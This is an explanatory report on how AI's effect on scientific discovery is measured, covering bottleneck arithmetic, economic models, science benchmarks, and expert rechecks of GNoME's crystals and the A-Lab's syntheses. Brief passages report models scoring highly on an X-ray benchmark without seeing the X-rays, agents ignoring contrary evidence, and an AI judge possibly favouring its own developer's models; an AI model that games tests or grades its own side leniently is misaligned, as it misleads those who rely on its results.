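# Do AI Tools Speed Up Scientific Discovery? How It Is Measured and What the Evidence Shows

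## What a faster discovery is and why faster steps may not produce one

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools for science are computer systems that do part of a researcher's work or help with it. Some do a single task, such as AlphaFold from Google DeepMind, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Others, such as large language models (LLMs) and agents, are general. An LLM is trained on text and can answer questions and write text and code. An agent uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, acting on its own between instructions. Researchers use these systems to search the literature, propose hypotheses, design molecules, analyze data and draft papers.

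Experts disagree about how much sooner discoveries will arrive because of AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The economist Daron Acemoglu left changes to the process of science out of his estimate that year of AI's effect on economic growth, because he thought large advances of that sort were unlikely within a decade. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl reviewed the debate in *AI in Science* (2026) and thought it too early to say who is right. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly due to the term "faster science", which can refer to several different quantities. A tool can greatly improve one of them without changing the others.

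### From a question to a result in use

Research starts with a question. A researcher forms a hypothesis about the answer and turns it into a candidate, a specific molecule, material, proof or design that might work. An experiment then tests the candidate. The candidate becomes a validated result if it meets the standard its field treats as decisive, such as a replicated experiment, a checked proof or a successful clinical trial. People may or may not go on to use the result.

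*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) describes the stages of discovering a new drug. Researchers first ask which disease target to pursue and then which therapeutic mechanism. They choose a candidate from about 10^60 druglike molecules, then take it through laboratory work, animal studies and the phases of clinical trials. Other fields follow the same path with different content. In explanatory science, researchers start with a surprising observation, propose a possible explanation, and run an experiment on something the explanation implies, according to *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025), an earlier draft of the 2026 chapter. Mathematicians start with an unproven conjecture, come up with an idea for a proof, and then verify it. Verification in mathematics needs no laboratory or patients. Real projects also go backward, for instance when a team can't find an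 idea that answers its question and has to change the question.

The usual measures of AI's contribution sit at different points on this path.

| Point on the path | Common measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the path begins | Benchmark score | Whether the skill helps in a real project |
| Question to experiment | Hours saved on a task | What researchers do with the hours |
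| Candidate | Number of molecules, materials or designs | How many of them work |
| After the experiment | Papers and citations | Whether the finding holds up |
| Validated result | Trial success, replication, checked proof | Whether anyone needs the result |
| Use | Adoption in products, treatments or further research | How much of the benefit is due to AI |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. It comes before the research path because no research project depends on the answers. Most of the other measures are proxies, which researchers record in place of the quantity they care about because they are quicker or cheaper to observe. Proxies can be necessary. A drug takes around ten years to develop, so anyone who wants to assess AI's effect sooner has to measure an earlier stage. But some or all of a gain measured there can be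 lost at any step between the proxy and the validated result.

### More, earlier, or better

A laboratory might run ten projects at a time, each lasting five years. If AI lets it run twenty at a time, its output doubles, but each project still takes five years, so no patient gets any particular treatment sooner. If AI instead shortens each project to four years, the results arrive a year earlier. AI could also leave the number and length of projects unchanged but help chemists choose a molecule that works over one that would have failed. This last gain would not show up in the number of papers or the length of projects, yet it could easily be the most valuable.

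"AI speeds up science" can mean that scientists produce more, get results earlier, or get better or different results, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Counting outputs can show that scientists produce more, but showing that results came earlier requires start and end dates. To show that results are better or different, researchers have to follow them until they hold up or fail, or show that people working without AI would not have reached them. One measure can also improve while another gets worse, as when a group publishes twice as many papers but a smaller share of them replicate.

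### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a company reports that it used AI to go from a disease target to a drug candidate in eighteen months. Knowing what AI contributed requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same research without the tool. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, and a study of AI's effect is about as good as the comparison it uses. An industry average is a poor comparison because the company may have picked an easy target or hired unusually good chemists. A selection effect is a gap that arises because the users of a tool, or the tasks they use it on, differed from the start.

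In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), chance decides who gets the tool, so any other differences between the groups are also due to chance. A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that gives a tool to some cases and not to comparable others, such as the release of a free database that covers some proteins and omits similar ones. Economists often analyze such events with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected cases with the change in the unaffected ones. If papers on the covered proteins rise from 10 to 16 a year, while papers on the omitted proteins rise from 10 to 13, the estimated effect is three papers a year. The other three would probably have appeared anyway, assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the database. No one can check that assumption directly.

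Randomization is the best way to deal with selection effects, but a randomized study can still be too short. An experiment of a few weeks can measure hours saved on a task, but it ends long before anyone knows whether a drug works. In studies that run for years, many projects are still unfinished when the researchers stop collecting data, so the analysis needs the time-to-event methods that medical statisticians use to study survival.

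### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Short studies mostly measure the task speed-up, which is how many times faster one step goes with AI than without it. This can be very different from the end-to-end speed-up, which is usually the figure of interest and measures how many times faster the whole process goes, from question to validated result.

Take a ten-year project with three years of desk work and seven years in laboratories and clinics. AI makes the desk work ten times faster, so it shrinks from three years to about four months. The project now takes 7.3 years instead of ten, an end-to-end speed-up of 1.37. If AI did the desk work instantly, the project would still take seven years, and the speed-up would be 1.43. In general, if a share s of the total time goes k times faster, then

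end-to-end speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

and however large k becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − s). Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, from the problem of speeding up a machine by improving some of its parts. The slow remainder is the bottleneck, the step whose pace limits the pace of the whole.

| Share of total time that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
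|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Doubling the speed of 60% of the work makes the whole process 1.43 times as fast, the same gain as doing 30% of the work in no time at all. The share of the work that AI speeds up matters more here than how much it speeds up each part. For a tenfold acceleration like Amodei's, AI would have to speed up steps that take up at least 90% of the time a discovery takes, including any time spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond.

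*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) develops this argument into a richer economic model. It starts from Amodei's question about the "marginal returns to intelligence" when other factors limit progress. In the model, research consists of many tasks, and the rate of progress is a kind of average of what a laboratory achieves on each. The parameter θ (theta) sets the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the arithmetic mean, so very high performance on a few tasks raises the overall rate. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, so the weakest tasks largely determine the rate.

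Jones assumes that machines of all kinds account for about a third of research spending, which is roughly what US and OECD statistics suggest. If those machines became infinitely productive and θ were −1, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But many of them are microscopes, centrifuges and buildings, which AI does not replace. If AI does half of the machine tasks, infinitely intelligent AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

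The figure of 2.25 is higher than the plain formula's ceiling of 1.5 for a one-third share. This is because Jones's model assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and moves what it saves on machine tasks to the human tasks. The human tasks then go 1.5 times faster as well, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25. This assumption is reasonable for work that more staff can speed up, but less reasonable for a five-year follow-up of patients, which takes five years at any budget. The plain formula is therefore often the safer guide to calendar time, while Jones's model describes progress per dollar.

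The maximum acceleration rises quickly as AI takes over tasks that people now do. With infinitely productive machines and θ = −1, progress can accelerate at most fourfold if AI takes over 25% of the human tasks, and at most 225-fold if it takes over 90%. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to do about half of the human tasks, no matter how good it is at them. Jones therefore expects the effect to differ greatly by field. A superhuman AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but it might have a modest effect in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

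The result depends heavily on θ. At θ = −1/2 instead of −1, the 2.25 becomes about 3.4. Jones's preferred value comes from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found θ below zero in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it examined, with a median near −1. But that study varied the people on a team, so applying its result to machines is an extrapolation. The supporting argument is historical. A computer now does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Jones similarly says that AlphaFold is a radical gain on a narrow set of tasks but does not alone speed up drug design very much. These examples make a θ close to 1 hard to believe, but they don't establish its value, since nobody has a good measure of how fast the understanding of the economy advances.

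The model can also guide the design of benchmarks. A typical benchmark score is the percentage of questions that an AI system gets right, which is an arithmetic mean. An average suits an exam, but one failed subtask in a rocket's design can destroy the rocket, so a system that gets 95% of the subtasks right may be of little use without someone to find the 5% it got wrong. Jones proposes that benchmark designers break real projects into tasks, compare AI and human performance and cost on each, and vary the inputs experimentally to estimate θ for the field.

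The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Agrawal and colleagues report a 2026 calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which infinite automation of all cognitive labor, about a third of GDP, raises output by only 50%. This calculation is the plain formula with s equal to one third.

### When the formula is wrong

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, done one after another, once each. Research often breaks all three assumptions.

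AI may remove a step instead of speeding it up. In the ten-year project above, suppose a prediction becomes reliable enough to replace two years of laboratory measurement. With the faster desk work, the project then takes 5.3 years, a speed-up of 1.89, which exceeds the supposed ceiling of 1.43. The formula is still correct, but the value of s was too low because it assumed that AI could not shorten the seven slow years. Estimates of s based on how researchers spend their time today will tend to be too low for the same reason.

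Steps may also run at the same time. If the desk work happens while the laboratory is busy with something else, speeding it up saves no time overall. But AI may make it easy to prepare ten candidates where the team used to prepare one. If each has a one-in-ten chance of working and the laboratory tests all of them together, there is a 65% chance that at least one works after a single round. Testing one candidate per round would take ten rounds on average to produce the first success. The drawback of testing them together is that the laboratory runs all ten tests even if the first candidate would have been enough.

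The third assumption, that the team goes through the steps only once, is the least accurate one in fields where most attempts fail. If one project in ten succeeds, each validated result takes the work of ten projects on average, including nine failures. Raising the success rate to one in five halves the work per success, even if no step gets faster. That is a larger saving than the example would get from making desk work instantaneous.

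The formula can also overestimate the gain. If AI triples the number of candidates but the laboratory still tests the same number each month, the extra candidates wait to be tested. Jones notes that new tools can create new human tasks, and that work sensitive to mistakes will need extra verification steps. Time saved writing code, for example, may be spent checking it.

### AI as a way of ordering a search

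The point about failures is central to the work of Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, who treat AI mainly as a way to decide what to test next. In their 2026 chapter, scientific productivity is the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. Making any one term ten times larger makes the whole product ten times larger, which is not true of Amdahl's sum. This conflicts with Jones less than it seems to, because of what the design term means. In the 2025 draft, it is the probability that a test succeeds, and the expected length of the search is one divided by that probability. Raising it from 1% to 10% cuts the expected number of tests from 100 to 10. The gain comes from avoiding failed tests, so it ends when every test succeeds. A low value for any term still lowers the whole product, which is how bottlenecks enter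 this model.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model discovery as a search through possible designs. A predictive model, which may be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each design a probability of success. The innovator ranks the designs and tests them from the top, stopping at the first success or when the next design's chance of success no longer justifies the cost of a test. A better model ranks the good designs higher. If the running total of the designs' chances of success (in a slightly adjusted form) is higher at every rank down to the old stopping point, and the innovator keeps that stopping point, discovery becomes more likely and the expected number of tests falls.

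A small example shows both this result and its limit. Suppose the old model offers ten designs worth testing, each with a 5% chance of success. The search succeeds 40% of the time and takes 8.0 tests on average. If a new model finds ten designs with a 10% chance each, the success rate rises to 65% and the average search falls to 6.5 tests. But with better odds, the innovator may find it worthwhile to test more designs. With twenty designs at 10%, the search succeeds 88% of the time and takes 8.8 tests on average, which is longer than before AI. The innovator is right to prefer this slower search because it is more likely to succeed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, had already found that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing at later stages in a model with several costly stages.

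The value of AI therefore depends heavily on testing capacity. Slow tests are best run in parallel, as in the round of ten above, while quick tests are best run in sequence because each result can end the search or improve the next prediction. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AI's gains may not materialize without heavy investment in testing. That investment could include "self-driving" laboratories, in which robots test what an AI proposes and feed the results back. They also warn that a field can get stuck with slow parallel testing, since moving to the faster system means reorganizing everything at once. These conclusions come from a theoretical model, which assumes that a positive test is always right and takes the quality of the predictions as given.

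### Better selection against greater volume

When tests are imperfect, the quality of predictions can matter more than their number. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate molecules work, and a screen catches 80% of them but also passes 5% of the rest. It passes 80 working molecules and 495 false ones, so its hit rate, the share of passed molecules that work, is 14%. Halving the false positive rate to 2.5% cuts the false ones to about 248 and raises the hit rate to 24%.

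Running twice as many molecules, 20,000, through the original screen instead doubles both the real candidates and the false ones, so the hit rate stays at 14%. A laboratory that can test only 100 candidates a year still finds 14 that work, compared with 24 using the better screen. Catching 90% of the good molecules instead of 80% raises the hit rate only to 15%, because good molecules are rare and most of the candidates that pass the screen are still false ones.

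Screening more candidates does help if the laboratory keeps only the highest scorers from the larger pool. How much it helps depends on whether the highest scorers are the best candidates. Scannell and Bosley (2016) simulated drug research to study this in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They call the relevant property predictive validity, which is the correlation between a candidate's score in a screen or disease model and the later outcome that matters, ideally success in patients. At a correlation of 1, the screen ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 its ranking is no better than chance. The simulation represents throughput as how strictly the laboratory selects, because keeping only the top thousandth of candidates requires screening a thousand for each one kept.

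Across much of the range examined, raising the correlation by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, improved the hit rate more than a tenfold increase in throughput. In some conditions, a change of that size could offset a hundredfold difference in throughput. Extra throughput helps a lot when the screen predicts well, but even several orders of magnitude more hardly help when it predicts poorly, because the top of the list is then little better than the middle. A laboratory should therefore get a screen that predicts well before making it fast.

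Combining several mediocre screens is an inefficient substitute for using one accurate screen. In one of their simulations, a tenth of the candidates are good and each screen passes the top tenth. A single screen whose scores have a 0.9 correlation with the real outcome needs 14 candidates for every good one it finds. Two screens at 0.7 need 33, and three at 0.6 need 70. The single screen also has the highest hit rate. Adding a second screen can lower the hit rate if its scores agree closely with the first screen's but only weakly with the real outcome. This matters when two AI models learn from the same data, because they are likely to share mistakes. Their agreement is then weak evidence of how a candidate will perform in patients.

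Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why new drugs became more expensive to develop even as many of the steps in drug research became much faster. Through the 1980s and 1990s, the number of druglike molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and from the mid-1990s the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the research cost of each new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold. Amdahl's law alone cannot explain this increase, because a bottleneck can hold the gain near zero, but costs rise only if something else gets worse.

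Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that predictive validity got worse. In their account, the best disease models led to good treatments, so researchers had less reason to keep using those models. Work moved to diseases whose models predict poorly and stayed there because nothing better was available. The simulation shows that a modest decline in validity would be enough to cancel enormous gains in throughput. It does not show that validity declined, and nobody has a record of average validity over those sixty years that could settle the question. Scannell and Bosley do point to a rise in drug approvals from about 2012, which they attribute to more predictive models for certain cancers and rare genetic diseases.

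An AI system that scores a billion molecules on how well they bind to a protein clearly increases throughput. How much it improves validity depends on how well binding predicts what happens in a patient, so a more accurate binding score helps only so far. A company can report the number of molecules screened that same week, but it can't know how well the scores correlate with clinical outcomes until enough of the candidates have succeeded or failed in people.

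## Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually the first evidence about a new AI system, because a developer can produce one before any scientist has used the system. Early science benchmarks used exam questions. Later ones use research-style problems or whole projects done on a computer, which are closer to research but harder to grade.

### From exam questions to whole projects

GPQA, released in November 2023, is a set of multiple-choice science questions that PhD experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Scoring it takes only an answer key. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, compared with 70% for experts, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, and the five other models compared in OpenAI's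 *GPT-6 Astra* had scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Scores are rising on harder exams too. On *ScienceArena* (2026), which takes its problems from thirteen science competitions, the best models earned the equivalent of medals on several international exams.

FrontierScience, which OpenAI released in December 2025, has an exam part and a research part. Former olympiad medalists and coaches wrote the 100 short-answer exam questions, and doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors wrote the 60 research problems (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026). Each research problem should take a researcher at least three to five hours. GPT-5 grades the answers using a 10-point rubric supplied by the problem's writer, and an answer needs seven points to pass. One problem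 is about how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel compound affects its properties. An answer earns a full point for explaining what a pattern in the compound's spectrum shows about its electrons, and half a point for only noticing the pattern.

GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research problems. In May 2026, Seed-2.0-Pro had the top score, 33.4%, on Wizwand's third-party leaderboard, *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*. With only 60 research problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so an eight-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

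The third type of benchmark gives an agent a whole project. In DiscoveryWorld, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024, an agent forms hypotheses and runs experiments in a simulated world. Ai2's later AstaBench tests agents on scientific tasks with different sets of tools. Terminal-Bench Science covers 70 research workflows. The newest example, FrontierML, gives agents 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine learning research projects. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported in November 2026 that all five models in its first test fell below the target.

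Progress on these tests is uneven, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor show.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

A biologist deciding whether to switch to the newer model could reach different conclusions depending on the benchmark. The newer model scores almost three times as high as the older one on Terminal-Bench Science, but about the same on GPQA Diamond and LifeSciBench.

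### Question scores and project results

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that answer questions well also do well on projects. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose research projects that interested them and divided these into 43 reusable pieces of work, or scenarios, such as predicting the product of a reaction. They then collected 1,125 questions about the scenarios. They also set up eight projects, including protein design, gene editing and a search for new crystals. In each project an LLM proposes candidates, a simulator or other program evaluates them, and the most promising ones go into the next round.

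The best models at the time scored between 0.60 and 0.75 on the questions, depending on the field, while GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. The differences within a field were much larger. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis planning (working backward from a molecule to simpler ingredients) but only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which record how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. Its average over all scenarios was 0.658, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. That average is a poor guide to either task, and the NMR step would hold back a chemist whose project needs both, as in Jones's model of bottlenecks.

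In some cases, scores on the questions predicted results on the projects. Models that were good at predicting molecular properties also did well at optimizing organic molecules. All the models did badly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and most failed to beat a simple evolutionary algorithm on a related physics project.

On other projects, models' question scores did not match their project results. No model was good at questions about transition metal complexes, compounds in which other molecules or ions surround a metal atom. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each needed fewer than 100 suggestions to find the complex with the best polarizability among 1.37 million. In retrosynthesis, the leading models did well on the questions but often proposed multi-step routes with invalid molecules or reactions, and they did not outperform traditional retrosynthesis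 models. The best LLM on that project was GPT-4o, an older model with much lower question scores than GPT-5.

A likely explanation is that a single mistake does more harm in planning a synthesis than in searching for complexes. In the search, the model can try again after the simulator identifies a bad suggestion, so 99 poor suggestions do little harm if the hundredth is excellent. A synthesis route, however, fails if any step fails. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets every step of a five-step route right only 44% of the time.

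Song and colleagues conclude that question scores only partly predict project performance. Eight projects can't establish much more than that, because a correlation across eight data points must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The project results are also proxies. A program calculated the polarizability of each complex, and a chemist would still have to make the compound and find a use for it.

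The study also found that longer reasoning and newer models brought only modest gains, which Song and colleagues saw as a sign of diminishing returns in discovery tasks. But they tested models from 2025 or earlier, and scores on Terminal-Bench Science have since jumped, so a general plateau seems doubtful.

### What a score would have to predict

Benchmark scores are evidence of faster discovery only if they predict validated results on new problems. Scannell and Bosley studied this property, called predictive validity, in drug screens, which assess molecules rather than AI tools. A direct test would give comparable research teams tools with different scores, let them work on unanswered questions, and count each team's validated results after a fixed time. Another team without AI would show how much any of the tools helped. OpenAI does not present FrontierScience as evidence of this kind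 and says that the benchmark "sits upstream" of the discoveries that matter. Even the randomized laboratory trial with novices, covered in a later section, measures an earlier stage than a validated discovery.

The test would also be slow. GPT-6 Astra came out only nine months after GPT-5.2, so in a field like drug development, the tools would be obsolete long before the test produced results.

Solutions can be checked much sooner in mathematics and theoretical physics, often as soon as they exist. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 unsolved problems from these fields and gave models up to 12 hours on each. A correct solution would itself be a new result, so this benchmark measures discovery more directly than the others do. However, the problems have no answer key, so four AI models judged the solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of the problems on average, and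 none of the other six models solved more than about 7%.

The judges disagreed about how many problems Astra had solved, counting 15, 13, 9 and 9. The highest count came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also an OpenAI model. It scored both OpenAI models higher than any other judge did, and all five models from other companies lower. It may be better at spotting flawed proofs, or it may favor arguments that resemble its own. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Astra ranked first under every judge.

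### Why the prediction may fail

Benchmark authors do part of the research before the test starts. They choose the question, state it clearly and supply the necessary information. They also tend to prefer problems whose answers are easy to check. Wang and colleagues also discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, which lowers the scores and puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. A score of 25% on the research problems therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 could do a quarter of a researcher's work.

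Another possibility is that a model learned the answers in training. OpenAI keeps several hundred FrontierScience questions private to detect this. Lew, Cao and Buehler (2026), in *ProjectionBench*, instead used 45 materials papers from the previous six months and had models predict the findings without internet access. Given only the topic and research question, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of about 0.70. (F1 combines the share of the paper's claims that a model predicts with the share of its predictions that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

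Testing models on new papers makes memorized answers less likely, but a high score may still mean that the findings were easy to guess. Seeing the null hypothesis, the assumption that a treatment has no effect, improved models' scores more than also seeing the experimental procedure did. Lew and colleagues set up the benchmark around results that reject the null hypothesis, so a model could raise its score by predicting the opposite of that hypothesis. The most valuable discoveries are often ones few people would have predicted, and a benchmark of typical papers contains few of them.

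Most of these tests also involve no physical experiment. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid battery electrolytes, the materials that carry ions between a battery's electrodes. A model may correctly calculate that a material conducts well, but the material may be impossible to make, or may form unwanted compounds when heated. If a sample conducts poorly in a test, the cause may be the material itself or a bad electrical contact. Finding the cause is a large part of the research, and a score for predicted conductivity doesn't measure this work.

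Grading by AI is less of a problem when experts have written a good answer key. On *ScienceArena*, two AI judges came within one point of the total scores that olympiad medalists gave. But a model can still reach a correct final answer through poor reasoning. Bisht and colleagues cite a study in which models got top scores on a chest X-ray benchmark without receiving the X-rays. They also cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after seeing evidence against it in only 26%.

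### Twelve models with similar ideas

Bisht and colleagues accept that AI systems are useful collaborators but argue that current ones are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. One of their reasons is that training models to give answers people prefer pushes them toward consensus. To measure how similar models' ideas are, they gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model proposed a new hypothesis ten times per paper. They converted each hypothesis to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with a maximum score of 1.

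For the materials papers, two hypotheses about the same paper had an average similarity of 0.72 when they came from the same model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers averaged only 0.39, so the shared subject of materials science doesn't fully explain the high figures. The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. The estimate was 2.9 for ten hypotheses from one model and 3.6 for one hypothesis from each of ten models. For the biology papers, it was 2.6 and 3.1.

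A laboratory that asks ten models for ideas may therefore get far fewer than ten distinct ones, and benchmarks that score each model separately would not show this. Song and colleagues found that leading models from different companies also often made the same mistakes on the hardest questions, so a majority vote among them would help little.

The experiment compared only finished models, so it can't show that preference training made them similar. The instructions also required each model to start from a gap or open question in the paper, which probably pushed them toward the same few ideas. Ten scientists given the same paper and instructions might also agree a lot, but the experiment didn't include any scientists. The similarity score also doesn't measure whether the shared ideas were good.

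### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still the quickest way to compare tools, and researchers can repeat them with one condition changed. Li and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.8-Max on the same 82 problems with and without web access. It solved five problems either way, but the number on which it made substantial partial progress rose from 59 to 68. Human researchers repeating the test would remember their first attempt. But comparisons require the same setup. When Li and colleagues changed only the software that ran the model, the number of problems solved fell from seven to five.

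Low scores can also help a laboratory avoid spending months on an unsuitable tool. A tool that can't do a task under ideal conditions is unlikely to do it in a real project, where the question is vaguer and the data are worse. In the transition metal study, however, models that failed the questions still searched well with a simulator's help. A low score on a whole project is therefore better grounds for rejecting a tool than a low score on questions about parts of a project.

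The case for using benchmark scores as evidence of scientific ability is strongest in mathematics, because solving a benchmark problem and proving a new theorem are similar kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced problems with known answers. According to OpenAI, it also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. A high score on a chemistry exam is weaker evidence that a model can help discover new compounds, because someone still has to make them.

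## Laboratory and expert checks of results produced with AI

Once chemists have made a compound that an AI system proposed, other researchers can check whether it is what the developers claimed. Such a check provides stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because nobody wrote an answer key in advance. It is also slower and more open to dispute, because a claim about a crystal or a drug needs laboratory work and expert judgment, whereas a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. Two materials projects that *Nature* published in November 2023 lost much of their claimed novelty when other researchers examined them.

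### GNoME's crystals

GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, proposes crystal structures and estimates their energy. A crystal counts as stable if it cannot reach a lower energy by breaking down into other compounds of the same elements. In *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues listed 2.2 million structures that were stable by this standard when compared with already known compounds. Almost 400,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. The paper called this an order-of-magnitude expansion in known stable materials.

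Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence that any of the compounds were at once novel, credible (meaning that someone could make them) and useful. More than 18,000 of the 384,870 stable entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 contain plutonium or other highly radioactive elements, so about 11% of the list has little practical use for these reasons alone. The paper's few examples of a useful property were lithium conductors for batteries, and their ingredients tend to break down at battery voltages.

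To check whether the entries were new, Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known compound. Most of the differences came from how GNoME's calculations treat similar atoms. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so alike that in a real crystal they mix at random over the same positions. The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and small repeating units, and they put each element in its own position. The result looks like a new, less symmetrical crystal, but a chemist who tried to make it would probably get a familiar crystal with the similar elements mixed.

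Ten entries are a small sample. Even if a quarter of the database's entries had truly new structures, a random ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. But the reviewers also compared the symmetry of all the entries with that of known crystals. The four most common symmetry types in the GNoME list all lack a center of symmetry, and they make up about 34% of it. Among known crystals, only one type without a center of symmetry is in the top 24, and it accounts for 1% of the structures. The problem with similar atoms therefore seems to affect the whole database. The reviewers still thought the approach was sound because the overall compositions were believable, and they expected the database to contain some striking compounds.

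As a check, Merchant and colleagues reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that the predictions are often right, but poor evidence of acceleration, since those chemists did not use GNoME. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, notes that only several hundred of the millions of structures predicted to be stable had been made at publication. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, attribute this gap to scarce data and the difficulty of synthesis, and argue that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight.

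### The A-Lab's syntheses

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was an attempt to close that gap. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software chooses the recipes, identifies the product from an X-ray pattern and tries another recipe if the first one fails. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that in 17 days it made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel. They published the failures too, so the total number of targets was clear, and the debate since then has been about the 41 reported successes.

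The positions and heights of the peaks in an X-ray pattern depend on how the atoms are arranged. The ordered and mixed versions of a compound can have nearly the same peaks, differing only in faint extra ones. Software that checks how well the predicted structure fits the pattern can therefore report a match when a known, mixed compound would fit just as well.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the X-ray patterns by hand and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. (They count 43 claimed materials instead of 41.) They found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the elements share positions. Cheetham and Seshadri found the same error in GNoME's list. For other A-Lab materials, the proposed structure fit the X-ray data poorly.

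Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He accepted that a human expert could analyze the patterns better than the software, but maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. The two positions are partly compatible, because a robot can make a powder that has the intended composition but is still a known material. The A-Lab is decent evidence that robots can work through more than three targets a day, but only weak evidence that they make discoveries at that rate. If a crystallographer has to recheck every pattern, the analysis becomes the new bottleneck.

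### Hypotheses in biology

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a group of agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist gives it a research goal, and the agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses, then combine the best. One early test was to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose which suggestions to test, and several of those inhibited leukemia cells in a dish. One of them, KIRA6, had no earlier published record against this cancer. These results are very early, since many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in people.

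A second test concerned liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term damage. The system suggested three types of proteins that control gene activity. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tested drugs against them on laboratory-grown clusters of human liver cells, along with two drugs that Peltz had picked. Drugs for two of the system's three suggestions reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. Including a human's choices in the same experiment is unusual and welcome, but five choices are too few to show who chooses better. If two of five drugs work, a random split into groups of three and two puts both in the larger group 30% of the time. The most promising drug, vorinostat, also had a precedent. It blocks enzymes called HDACs, and researchers had reported in 1999 that another HDAC blocker restrained scar-forming cells from rat livers.

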